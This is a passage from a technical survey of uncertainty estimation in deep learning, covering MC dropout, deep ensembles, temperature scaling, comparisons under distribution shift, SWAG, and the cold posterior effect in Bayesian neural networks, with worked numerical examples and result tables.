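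Gillis and Trappenberg consider MC dropout's uncertainty estimates limited. The thinned networks are highly correlated, so the method tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data, and it generally does worse than deep ensembles when the data distribution shifts. The dropout rate also sets both the strength of regularisation and the size of the uncertainty. They still regard the method as a widely used baseline and a lightweight option when computation is limited.

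*Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) used a dropout rate of 12.5% because its classifier was most accurate with rates between 8% and 18%. The rate also determined how uncertain the classifier would appear, although it was chosen only for accuracy.

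## Deep ensembles and tests on shifted data, 2016 to 2020

An ensemble's members are ordinary networks that differ only because training is random, and there is no dropout rate to set. By 2016, entrants in image-recognition contests had long averaged several networks to gain accuracy, but researchers had paid little attention to the quality of the averaged probabilities. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell of DeepMind examined these probabilities in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, released in 2016 and published the next year. They offered the deep ensemble as a non-Bayesian alternative to variational inference and MC dropout.

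### The recipe

The recipe starts with the loss. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. The NLL and the Brier score are both proper. If an event happens 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected NLL of 0.611, against 0.693 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.765 for 0.9. Classifiers usually train on the NLL already, so nothing changes for them. Networks that predict a number usually train on squared error, which takes no account of uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave these networks a second output, the variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and trained both outputs on the NLL of a Gaussian, which up to a constant is

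$$\frac{\log\sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

When the predicted mean is off by 2, this loss is 7.31 for a stated standard deviation of 0.5, 1.19 for 2, and 2.32 for 10. The loss is therefore lowest when the stated standard deviation is about as large as the typical error on similar inputs.

Each member starts from its own random weights and sees the examples in its own random order, but all members train on the whole data set. An older technique, bagging, gives each member a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse. They recommend five members and average the predicted probabilities with equal weights. For a numerical output, they replace the mixture of $M$ Gaussians with a single one that has the same mean and variance:

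$$\mu_*(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m(x), \qquad \sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\mu_m(x)-\mu_*(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

The first part of the variance is the average noise variance that the members predict for the data, and the second is the variance of their predictions. If three members predict 4, 5 and 9 with variances of 1, 1 and 4, the ensemble predicts 6 with a variance of 2 + 4.67 = 6.67.

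Adversarial training, an optional step, adds a copy of each training example shifted slightly in a direction that raises the loss. On photographs of house numbers, its benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. Most later work leaves it out.

### What five networks improved

On the ten regression data sets that Gal and Ghahramani had used, the ensemble had a lower NLL than MC dropout on eight but a higher root mean squared error on eight. On the yacht data, for example, the ensemble had an NLL of 1.18 against 1.55 for MC dropout, and an error of 1.58 against 1.11. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the higher errors to training on the NLL instead of squared error. MC dropout also used one noise level for a whole data set, whereas each ensemble member predicted a noise level for every input, so part of the gain in NLL probably comes from this difference and not from averaging.

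The results on ImageNet, a set of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, isolate the effect of averaging:

| Members | Error | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Going from one member to five removed 3.1 points of error, and the next five removed only 0.4.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters, which belong to none of the learned classes. A classifier should spread its probability over many labels for such inputs. The entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, measures this spread. It is zero when one label has all the probability and 2.30 when ten labels share it equally. MC dropout's predictions for some letters had an entropy near zero, so it classified them as digits with high confidence. The ensemble's entropy on letters rose as they added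 members. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

### Temperature scaling

The low-cost rival to all these methods is temperature scaling. If $s_k$ is a trained network's raw score for label $k$, the method uses

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where the constant $T$ is the temperature. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $T=1$ and of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T=2$. The best $T$ is the one with the lowest NLL on held-out data.

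At that minimum, the derivative of the NLL with respect to $1/T$ is zero, so the average score of the right label equals the average of $\sum_k p_k s_k$, the expected score under the network's predictions. It follows that the average entropy of the predictions on the held-out data equals their average NLL. Guo and colleagues found that the best $T$ kept rising during training, as the network grew more overconfident. A single $T$ helped some networks much more than others. For their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the largest gap between accuracy and confidence in any bin fell from 35.5% to 4.7%, but for another design it fell only from 21.5% to 19.4%.

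The equality also need not hold on data of a different kind. If the network makes more mistakes there, its NLL rises while $T$ stays the same. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) notes that temperature scaling has no mechanism for improving calibration on such data.

### The 2019 comparison under growing shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is tested or used on. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They tuned every method on ordinary held-out data, except on ImageNet, where they did no tuning, and then made the test data increasingly different from the training data. They rotated and moved MNIST digits, and they distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways,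 such as blurring, at five strengths each. They tested a text classifier trained on ten newsgroup topics with posts on ten others. For a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, trained on 37 million examples from the company Criteo, they replaced a growing share of the categorical inputs with random values.

Ovadia and colleagues compared a single network, the same network with temperature scaling, MC dropout, mean-field variational inference and an ensemble of ten networks. They also tried dropout and variational inference on the last layer alone. The table gives the median over all the shifted versions of each test set.

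| Method | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 ECE | ImageNet NLL | ImageNet ECE | Criteo NLL | Criteo ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.120 | 0.127 | 2.912 | 0.102 | 0.788 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.871 | 0.049 | 2.837 | 0.072 | 0.829 | 0.113 |
| MC dropout | 0.771 | 0.034 | 3.046 | 0.043 | 0.577 | 0.085 |
| Variational inference | 0.823 | 0.064 | – | – | 7.479 | 0.254 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.653 | 0.037 | 2.446 | 0.032 | 0.552 | 0.100 |

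The ensemble had the lowest NLL on all three data sets and the highest accuracy on the distorted images. Its advantage in calibration grew as the shift increased. On CIFAR-10, the ECE at the 75th percentile of the distortions was 0.110 for the ensemble, 0.174 for MC dropout, 0.180 for temperature scaling and 0.288 for the single network.

Temperature scaling did well on ordinary test data and under mild shift, but its calibration error rose quickly as the shift increased. On the advertising data, it did worse than no correction.

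Ovadia and colleagues rank MC dropout second, but its results were mixed. On ImageNet it had a much lower calibration error than the single network but a higher NLL, so its confidence matched its accuracy better but its predictions were less informative. On the advertising data, its Brier score was better than the ensemble's once more than 60% of the categorical values were random. The last-layer methods, which need little extra computation, barely improved on the single network and were sometimes worse.

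Variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary MNIST digits but the best by a wide margin on heavily shifted ones. It failed on the advertising data, and Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work on ImageNet. These results are a good reason to distrust conclusions about uncertainty drawn from MNIST alone.

Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit, although ensembles of up to 50 still improved slightly. Doubling the width of a single network did not match the gain under medium or strong shift. Later work took this comparison much further. The ensembles needed ten times the training and storage of MC dropout, which trains and stores one network.

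Ensembles reduced the effects of shift, but every method still became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew. In a further test, classifiers of DNA sequences were trained on ten classes of bacteria, then tested on sequences from those ten and 60 others. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

### What each method is worth in ensemble members

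Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, proposed deep ensembles as a yardstick for differences in NLL, since a difference of 0.1 means little on its own. They compared methods on undistorted test images, with each method at its best temperature, because NLL is so sensitive to temperature that the ranking can otherwise come out in almost any order. To avoid giving up training data, they split the test set in half at random, fitted $T$ on each half, measured the NLL on the other, and repeated this five times.

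The correction removed much of the apparent benefit of the Bayesian methods. On CIFAR-10, a single network with the right temperature came close to MC dropout, variational inference and a Laplace approximation on three of the four network designs.

A method's deep ensemble equivalent is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that matches its NLL, with interpolation between whole numbers. To measure it, Ashukha and colleagues trained 128 networks of every design on each CIFAR data set and 50 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, one network had an NLL of 0.935, and averaging 50 samples from a variational network gave 0.920. An ensemble of two independent networks would have a lower NLL than that, and by interpolation the 50 samples are equivalent to only 1.2 networks. The table lists the equivalents for 100 samples on CIFAR-100 and 50 on ImageNet.

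| Method | CIFAR-100, VGG network | CIFAR-100, wide residual network | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| MC dropout | 1.1 | 1.5 | – |
| Variational inference | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| SWAG | 5.9 | 6.0 | – |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 5.8 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Cyclical sampling | 28.2 | 18.8 | – |
| Snapshot ensemble | 26.8 | 20.0 | 4.2 |

The methods in the first three rows add noise around one solution. SWAG and fast geometric ensembling collect several weight settings near one solution. The methods in the last two rows, snapshot ensembles and cyclical sampling, restart the search within a single training run. A snapshot ensemble repeatedly raises the learning rate, lowers it to almost zero, and saves the weights at the end of each cycle. Cyclical sampling does much the same with added random noise. On the CIFAR data sets, methods that save weights during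 one run typically needed between a fifth and half as many training epochs as a deep ensemble of the same quality. They also needed many more members, so prediction could take up to 25 times as much computation.

Ashukha and colleagues found that test-time augmentation, which averages one network's predictions over randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image, was another strong competitor. On ImageNet, one network with 50 random crops had an NLL of 0.805, the same as ten networks each given only the centre of the image. Combining the two kinds of averaging lowered the NLL further, to 0.739 for 50 networks with one random crop each.

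### Separate runs find different functions

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, investigated why independent training runs help an ensemble so much more than samples around one solution. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and compared pairs of networks by the share of test images on which their predicted labels differ. Distance between the weights would be a poor measure of how much two networks differ, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but not the function.

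Weights saved at different points of one training run made similar predictions. Runs from different random starts reached about the same accuracy but disagreed with each other much more. Fort and colleagues then sampled around a single trained network using dropout, an independent Gaussian for each weight, a Gaussian that included the main correlations between weights, and steps in random directions. Some samples had weights far from those of the trained network, but all made predictions close to its own.

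Networks that make more mistakes also disagree more, so Fort and colleagues divided the disagreement by the error rate and plotted the result against accuracy. Two networks that are 90% accurate on ten classes and make independent errors would disagree on 18.9% of images. Networks from independent runs disagreed less than they would have if their errors were independent, but at a given accuracy they were more diverse than samples from any of the four methods. This difference in diversity was larger on harder data sets and with stronger networks.

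The difference is largest on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 classifiers photographs of house numbers and measured the KL divergence of five predictions from their average. It was 0.384 for independent runs, about 0.15 for weights from one run or from random directions, 0.087 for the correlated Gaussian and 0.034 for the independent Gaussian. Averaging five nearly identical predictions does not reduce overconfidence, which explains why the ensembles in Ovadia and colleagues' tests gained most under strong shift.

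Two modes are often connected by a curved path along which the loss stays low. Fort and colleagues confirmed this, but found that the predictions change along the path, so the solutions at its two ends are still different functions. They also found that randomness in the starting weights added more diversity than randomness in the order of the examples, though both added some.

A recent climate study found the same effect outside image recognition. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained ensembles of 100 networks to predict El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, in climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100. They trained one ensemble only on the years before 1950. As the simulated climate warmed, disagreement among its members was a reliable sign of the growing errors, while the uncertainty in each member's own predictions became a less reliable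 guide. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, applied to the Brier score, this disagreement equals the ensemble's improvement over its average member, so the ensemble's advantage also grew with the warming.

### SWAG and MultiSWAG

Fort and colleagues also found that sampling around each solution and training several solutions have complementary benefits. Wilson and Izmailov turned this combination into a method. It builds on SWAG, which Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, introduced as a way to get a Gaussian posterior from ordinary training:

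1. Train a network in the usual way.
2. Continue with a constant, fairly high learning rate, so that the weights wander around the solution instead of settling.
3. Save the weights at regular intervals, and keep a running average $\bar w$ of them and a running average of their squares. The difference $\overline{w^2}-\bar w^2$ is the variance of each weight, and these variances form a diagonal matrix $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$.
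4. Keep the last $K$ deviations from the average as the columns of a matrix $D$. Ashukha and colleagues used $K=20$.
5. Draw weights from the Gaussian
$$\mathcal{N}\Bigl(\bar w,\; \tfrac12\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \tfrac{1}{2(K-1)}DD^{\top}\Bigr)$$
and average the predictions.

If the saved values of one weight are 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, their mean is 1.0 and their variance is 0.02, so the standard deviation is about 0.14. The matrix $D$ records how the weights vary together, which mean-field methods ignore. The two parts of the covariance both estimate the spread of the weights, so each is multiplied by one half.

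MultiSWAG runs SWAG from several random starts and averages over samples from all the Gaussians. With $J$ starts and $S$ samples from each,

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{JS}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y\mid x, w_{js}).$$

Training MultiSWAG takes about as long as training a deep ensemble, but prediction takes $S$ times as many forward passes. Wilson and Izmailov report that MultiSWAG had better accuracy and NLL than ordinary training or a single Gaussian.

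It also reduced double descent, in which test error peaks at the width where a network can only just fit its training set. With MultiSWAG, performance instead improved steadily with width. Wilson and Izmailov found that averaging over several modes mattered more for this than averaging within one. They note that well-tuned weight decay can also reduce the peak.

### Are ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian because it combines models rather than selecting among them. Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true and puts more and more weight on the best one as data accumulate, so it amounts to a cautious form of model selection. An ensemble keeps combining models however much data arrives, which can be an advantage when none of them is true.

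Wilson and Izmailov dispute the contrast between deep ensembles and Bayesian methods. They argue that an accurate posterior predictive distribution does not require samples from the posterior, or even a faithful approximation of it, as long as the averaged networks differ in their predictions. Suppose the posterior has two equally probable modes. Networks in one give a label a probability of 0.9 and networks in the other give it 0.3, so the correct average is 0.6. A Gaussian around the first mode yields 0.9 however many samples one draws, but two ensemble members, one in each mode, yield 0.6. In their experiments, deep ensembles approximated the Bayesian predictive distribution better than standard single-mode methods did.

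The example depends on the two modes being equally probable. If the first mode had 90% of the posterior probability, the correct average would be 0.84, and the Gaussian's 0.9 would be closer than the ensemble's 0.6. An ensemble weights each mode by how often training from random starts reaches it, which may not match the mode's posterior probability.

McAfee and Barnes summarise a further objection from the literature, that even an infinite ensemble does not converge to the posterior, because each member ends at a local peak. For the coin that landed heads seven times in ten tosses, the posterior has only one peak, so every member ends at a bias of 0.7, however many are trained, although the exact posterior is spread over a range of values. The objection has mattered little in practice, because ensembles with convergence guarantees have not beaten plain ones. One variant pulls each member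 towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero, which, according to Gillis and Trappenberg, makes the ensemble approximate the posterior.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, argue that ensembles are exactly Bayesian if one lets the data choose the prior. Empirical Bayes picks the prior $\pi$ with the highest evidence. The evidence is an average of the likelihood over the prior, so it cannot exceed the highest likelihood:

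$$p_\pi(\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}\bigl[p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\bigr] \;\le\; \max_w\, p(\mathcal{D}\mid w).$$

If the prior can be any distribution, the marginal likelihood is highest when the prior puts all its probability on the weight settings that fit the training data best. These settings all have the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior. If every member of an ensemble has reached the highest likelihood, averaging the members' predictions is exact averaging over such a posterior.

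The proof is correct, but it needs strong assumptions. A classifier that separates its training data can always raise its likelihood by scaling up its weights, so a maximum-likelihood setting exists only if the weights are bounded, and weight decay or early stopping keeps ensemble members from reaching it. The learned prior also resembles the "Sure Thing" hypothesis that worried MacKay, because it assigns certainty in advance to whatever the data turned out to favour. In the coin example, it puts all its probability on a bias of 0.7. The theorem holds equally for a prior concentrated on one trained network and a prior spread over five, so it gives no reason to prefer the five.

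## Sampling the posterior and the cold posterior effect, 2020 to 2024

Whether ensembles count as Bayesian matters only if the exact Bayesian average predicts well. For years nobody could check this on networks of realistic size, so when a variational network or MC dropout did poorly, researchers could blame the approximation. In 2020 a group at Google drew samples that should have been close to the true posterior, and found that averaging the samples' predictions gave worse results than a single network trained in the ordinary way.

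### Temperatures below one

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled from a whole family of distributions,

$$p_T(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \bigl[p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)\bigr]^{1/T} = e^{-J(w)/T}, \qquad J(w) = -\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w) - \log p(w).$$

The temperature $T$ changes the distribution over weights, unlike temperature scaling, which changes a trained network's scores. At $T=1$ the formula is Bayes' rule, and a posterior with $T<1$ is called a cold posterior. At $T=0.1$ it gives the posterior for ten copies of every example, under a Gaussian prior with a tenth of the variance. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the MAP estimate. For the coin that landed heads seven times in ten tosses, $T=0.1$ has the same effect as seeing 70 heads in 100 tosses. The posterior mean moves from 0.667 to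 0.696, and the standard deviation shrinks from 0.131 to 0.045.

To draw the samples, Wenzel and colleagues added noise to ordinary training:

$$m \leftarrow (1-h\gamma)\,m - h\,\nabla \tilde J(w) + \sqrt{2\gamma h T}\;\epsilon, \qquad w \leftarrow w + h\,m .$$

Here $\tilde J$ is an estimate of $J$ from a small batch of examples, $h$ is the step size, $\gamma$ is a friction constant and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise drawn anew at each step. Without the noise term, this is gradient descent with momentum, so a step takes little more computation than a normal training step. The method leaves out the accept-or-reject test of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so its samples follow the target distribution only approximately.

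They tested a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. On CIFAR-10, the average at $T=1$ was worse than one ordinarily trained network. Accuracy and NLL improved markedly below $T=0.1$, and even at $T=0.0001$ the average beat the single network. The best temperatures for the film reviews were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Averaging networks therefore still helped, though not with the weighting that Bayes' rule prescribes.

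This cold posterior effect called the Bayesian approach into question. If the prior and the likelihood describe how the data arose, averaging predictions over the posterior at $T=1$ gives the best possible predictions on average. Researchers had spent thirty years making their approximations to the posterior more accurate, and the result implied that this could make predictions worse. It also cast doubt on earlier successes, because Wenzel and colleagues found that many published methods had used a sharpened posterior, in one case because of a programming mistake, and that variational methods had multiplied the divergence by factors from 1/2 down to 0.00001. They knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T=1$.

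They first looked for errors in their sampling. On artificial data generated by small networks with weights drawn from the prior, their sampler agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and both did best at $T=1$. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect. They extrapolated that infinitely many samples at $T=1$ would give an NLL of 0.341 on CIFAR-10, still worse than averaging samples at $T<1$, so more samples would not remove it either. They also suspected the prior, an independent standard normal for every weight. Networks drawn from it assigned nearly all the training images to the same few classes. But the effect remained at every prior variance they tried.

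### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 chips

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, removed the sampler's shortcuts by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with its accept-or-reject test and gradients over the full training set, on 512 of Google's TPU chips. They used a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 40,960 training images each, and the film-review network. On each dataset they ran three chains (separate sequences of samples from different random starts) and discarded the first 50 samples of each chain, leaving 720 samples for CIFAR-10, 120 for CIFAR-100 and 1,200 for the reviews. One CIFAR sample took 70,248 gradient steps and about an hour. The CIFAR-10 run used as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training, against 25,000 for an ensemble of 50 networks. They did not propose the method for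 practical use.

At $T=1$ the sampled average had higher accuracy and lower NLL than both a single network trained in the ordinary way and the deep ensemble on all three data sets. Calibration error was worst for the single network and similar for the others. Many individual samples were overconfident. On some test images the chain moved between giving the right label a probability near 1 and near 0, and only the average was well calibrated.

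They also used the samples as a reference for cheaper methods. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and the reference predict the same label. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so predictions of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4) are 0.1 apart. In the table, the row for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo compares one chain with the other two, which shows how close a method could reasonably come to the reference. The last column gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs with distortions such as blur and noise.

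| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Noisy gradient descent | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Noisy gradient descent with momentum and cycles | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |

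Deep ensembles, which their inventors called non-Bayesian, came closer to the Bayesian reference predictions than mean-field variational inference. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's argument that averaging several modes matters more than describing one mode well. The noisy-gradient samplers came closest and matched the reference's accuracy using a tiny fraction of the computation.

The gain over ordinary training is smaller than it looks because none of these networks used data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped or shifted copies of the images. In Wenzel and colleagues' experiments, a similar 20-layer network reached 92.2% accuracy through ordinary training with augmentation and all 50,000 images. That single network was more accurate than the best Bayesian average without augmentation.

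### Data augmentation

Augmentation also turned out to explain most of the cold effect on images. Izmailov and colleagues ran the 2020 sampling code again with and without augmentation, and with two ways of normalising the activations inside the network:

| Network | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, augmented | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
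| Filter response normalisation, augmented | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch normalisation, not augmented | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response normalisation, not augmented | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped with data augmentation and hurt without it. On the film reviews, which were not augmented, the 2020 code at its default settings gave an NLL of 0.35 at $T=1$, while Wenzel and colleagues had reported 0.45. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, no other temperature beat $T=1$ on accuracy or NLL for these reviews.

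Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, worked out why. Suppose that augmentation can turn each image $x_i$ into $K$ versions $t_1(x_i),\dots,t_K(x_i)$, and that each training step uses one of them at random. Averaged over many steps, the noisy sampler then draws from

$$p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{K} p\bigl(y_i \mid t_j(x_i), w\bigr)^{1/K}.$$

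Each of an image's $K$ augmented versions counts as only $1/K$ of an example. If the network treats the versions as unrelated images, it learns each label as if the likelihood had a temperature of $K$, and fits the training images too loosely. Cooling to $T=1/K$ restores the full weight of each version. This gives too much weight to versions that look alike, because a shifted copy of a photograph is not new evidence. The best temperature should therefore lie between $1/K$ and 1, and should fall as the augmentation becomes more varied.

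The experiments matched this. For an 18-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, NLL was lowest at $T=1$ when the only augmentation was flips ($K=2$). With random crops, with or without flips ($K\approx100$), it was lowest at $T$ between 0.01 and 0.1. With AugMix, a much more varied policy, it was lowest at $T=0.0001$ or below.

Kapoor and colleagues also criticised the standard model of the labels because it has no setting for how often labels are wrong. Suppose every set of probabilities over 100 classes is equally plausible before an image's label is seen. Seeing the label then raises the expected probability of that class only from 1% to 2/101, about 2%. At $T=0.01$ the figure is 50.5%, which is more sensible for data sets with few wrong labels. A real network's prior over predictions is not uniform, so the example is only an illustration. Their alternative keeps $T=1$ and uses a prior that favours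 confident predictions on the training images. With augmentation on CIFAR-10, this model was about equally accurate at every temperature, while the standard one needed $T=0.001$.

Not everyone accepts this conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues describe another group that built a proper likelihood for augmented data, which averages the network's predictions over all augmented versions of an image, and still found a cold posterior effect. Kapoor's group replies that a likelihood can be mathematically valid and still describe the data badly.

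### Curated labels

A different account blames the way researchers build data sets. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, notes that the makers of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet kept only images whose labels were unambiguous. Suppose that $S$ people label each image independently and that it enters the data set only if they all agree. The probability that they agree on label $y$ is

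$$p(y \mid x, w)^S,$$

which is the ordinary likelihood at a temperature of $1/S$. If a person would call an image a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1, two labellers agree on "cat" with probability 0.81 and on "dog" with probability 0.01. In the remaining 0.18 of cases they disagree, and the image is thrown away. A label in a curated data set is therefore stronger evidence than a single person's opinion, and a Bayesian who ignores the curation is too cautious.

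On artificial data the best temperature fell roughly as $1/S$. Aitchison then used Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers had classified each galaxy. Cooling cut both the test error and the NLL by a factor of about three on a subset of the galaxies with the most agreement, but by only about 20% on a random subset. When he added wrong labels to the training data, the cold posterior effect weakened and finally reversed.

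He also trained on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each labelled by about 50 people. The cold effect was strong with one label per image and almost vanished with all 50. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because 50 agreeing labels enter the likelihood as one label at $T=0.02$, so most of the cooling came from the extra labels. Noci and Roth (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, produced the effect by curating data artificially but did not find it in a real curated data set.

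### Poor priors

The evidence that priors cause the effect is weaker. Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with three quite different priors to classify film reviews, and accuracy ranged only from 86.3% to 86.9%. The method beat ordinary training at every prior variance they tried, though a very small variance reduced its performance. A separate 2021 study found that heavy-tailed priors, which allow a few large weights, reduced the cold posterior effect in some networks but not in convolutional networks trained with data augmentation.

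Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested methods that people use in practice. They combined seven approximate methods with four families of priors and three image data sets, left out augmentation, and varied $T$ from 1 down to 0.0000001. The results depended heavily on the method and hardly at all on the prior family. Bayes by Backprop and IVON, both mean-field methods, needed cooling and still did worst. A Laplace approximation gave mixed results. The performance of ensembles whose members repel each other during training changed little with temperature, and they often matched or beat ordinary training.

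Some of the cold posterior effect comes from the approximation, because removing data augmentation eliminates the effect for samples close to the true posterior but not for mean-field networks. In those networks, independent noise on the weights can make the predictions vary more than they should. However, Cheng and colleagues kept the width of each prior fixed and chose training settings by accuracy, so their results provide little evidence about better-designed priors or the best achievable calibration.

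### Underfitting

What the explanations have in common is a posterior at $T=1$ that fits the training data too loosely. A short calculation shows why cooling then helps. Let $L(w)$ be the total training loss and let the temperature act on the likelihood alone, so that the posterior is proportional to $p(w)\,e^{-L(w)/T}$. Differentiating the average loss gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{d(1/T)} = -\mathrm{Var}[L] \le 0 .$$

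Cooling always improves the average fit to the training data. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that cooling can improve predictions on new data only if the posterior at $T=1$ underfits, and that a wrong prior or likelihood causes the cold posterior effect only when it leads to underfitting.

The same work proves that a cold posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior under a different prior and likelihood. For example, if measurements have Gaussian noise with variance 1 but the model assumes a variance of 4, the posterior gives the data too little weight. Setting $T=1/4$ raises the likelihood to the fourth power, which corrects the assumed variance to 1. Tuning $T$ is then a crude way of choosing a better model. Wilson and Izmailov had argued for such an interpretation in 2020, and Wenzel and colleagues had rejected their argument as mistaken.

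Noci and Roth found that data curation, data augmentation and bad priors can each produce the cold posterior effect on their own, and they expect no simple fix. The effect also appears without human labelling. In *Priors Matter* (2025), agents that learned simplified Atari games from rewards scored higher at lower temperatures.

Bayesian averaging is meant to keep a network from relying too heavily on its training data, but with standard priors and likelihoods it often relies on them too little. Correcting this requires choosing the temperature $T$ on held-out data.

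### Noise on pixels that were always zero

On distorted photographs (the last column of the table of sampled predictions), Hamiltonian Monte Carlo lost its advantage over a single network and fell six points behind the ensemble. On the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a MAP estimate.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to weights that the training data do not constrain. The corner pixels of MNIST digits always have a value of zero. A weight on such a pixel is multiplied by zero for every training image, so it has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for this weight is the same as its prior, and each network in the Bayesian average has a different random value for it. Ordinary training with weight decay sets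 the weight to zero, because only the penalty affects it.

The difference is invisible until noise reaches those pixels at test time. Suppose that 100 of them take values of 0.5, and that the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. Each hidden unit in a sampled network then receives an extra random input with standard deviation

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{100 \times 0.5^2} = 0.5,$$

while the MAP network receives nothing extra. In a linear model these random inputs would cancel in the average. A network is nonlinear, so they do not, and they corrupt the prediction.

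Pixels that are always zero are the simplest case. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in training, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior. Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same holds for any linear combination of inputs that is constant over the training set, and extended the result to convolutional layers, where it applies to small patches of the image. When they added noise to MNIST test images along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, the Bayesian average performed much worse but the MAP network did not. When they added noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied most, the two were about equally robust.

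With a convolutional network and one of the priors tested, the Bayesian average did no better than guessing on digits under artificial fog, whereas a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. The ensemble avoids this failure because it averages approximate MAP estimates, all of which have near-zero weights in these directions. Weight decay drives those weights toward zero. Without it, the unused weights stay at their random starting values.

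Cooling the posterior to $T=0.01$ helped against some kinds of noise but made other distortions worse. A better remedy is to give the first layer's weights a prior with the covariance of the training inputs,

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is that covariance and $\epsilon$ a small constant. A direction in which the inputs never vary then has a prior variance of only $\epsilon$. This made Bayesian averages competitive with deep ensembles on many shifted data sets, though on images with altered contrast they remained worse than one MAP network.

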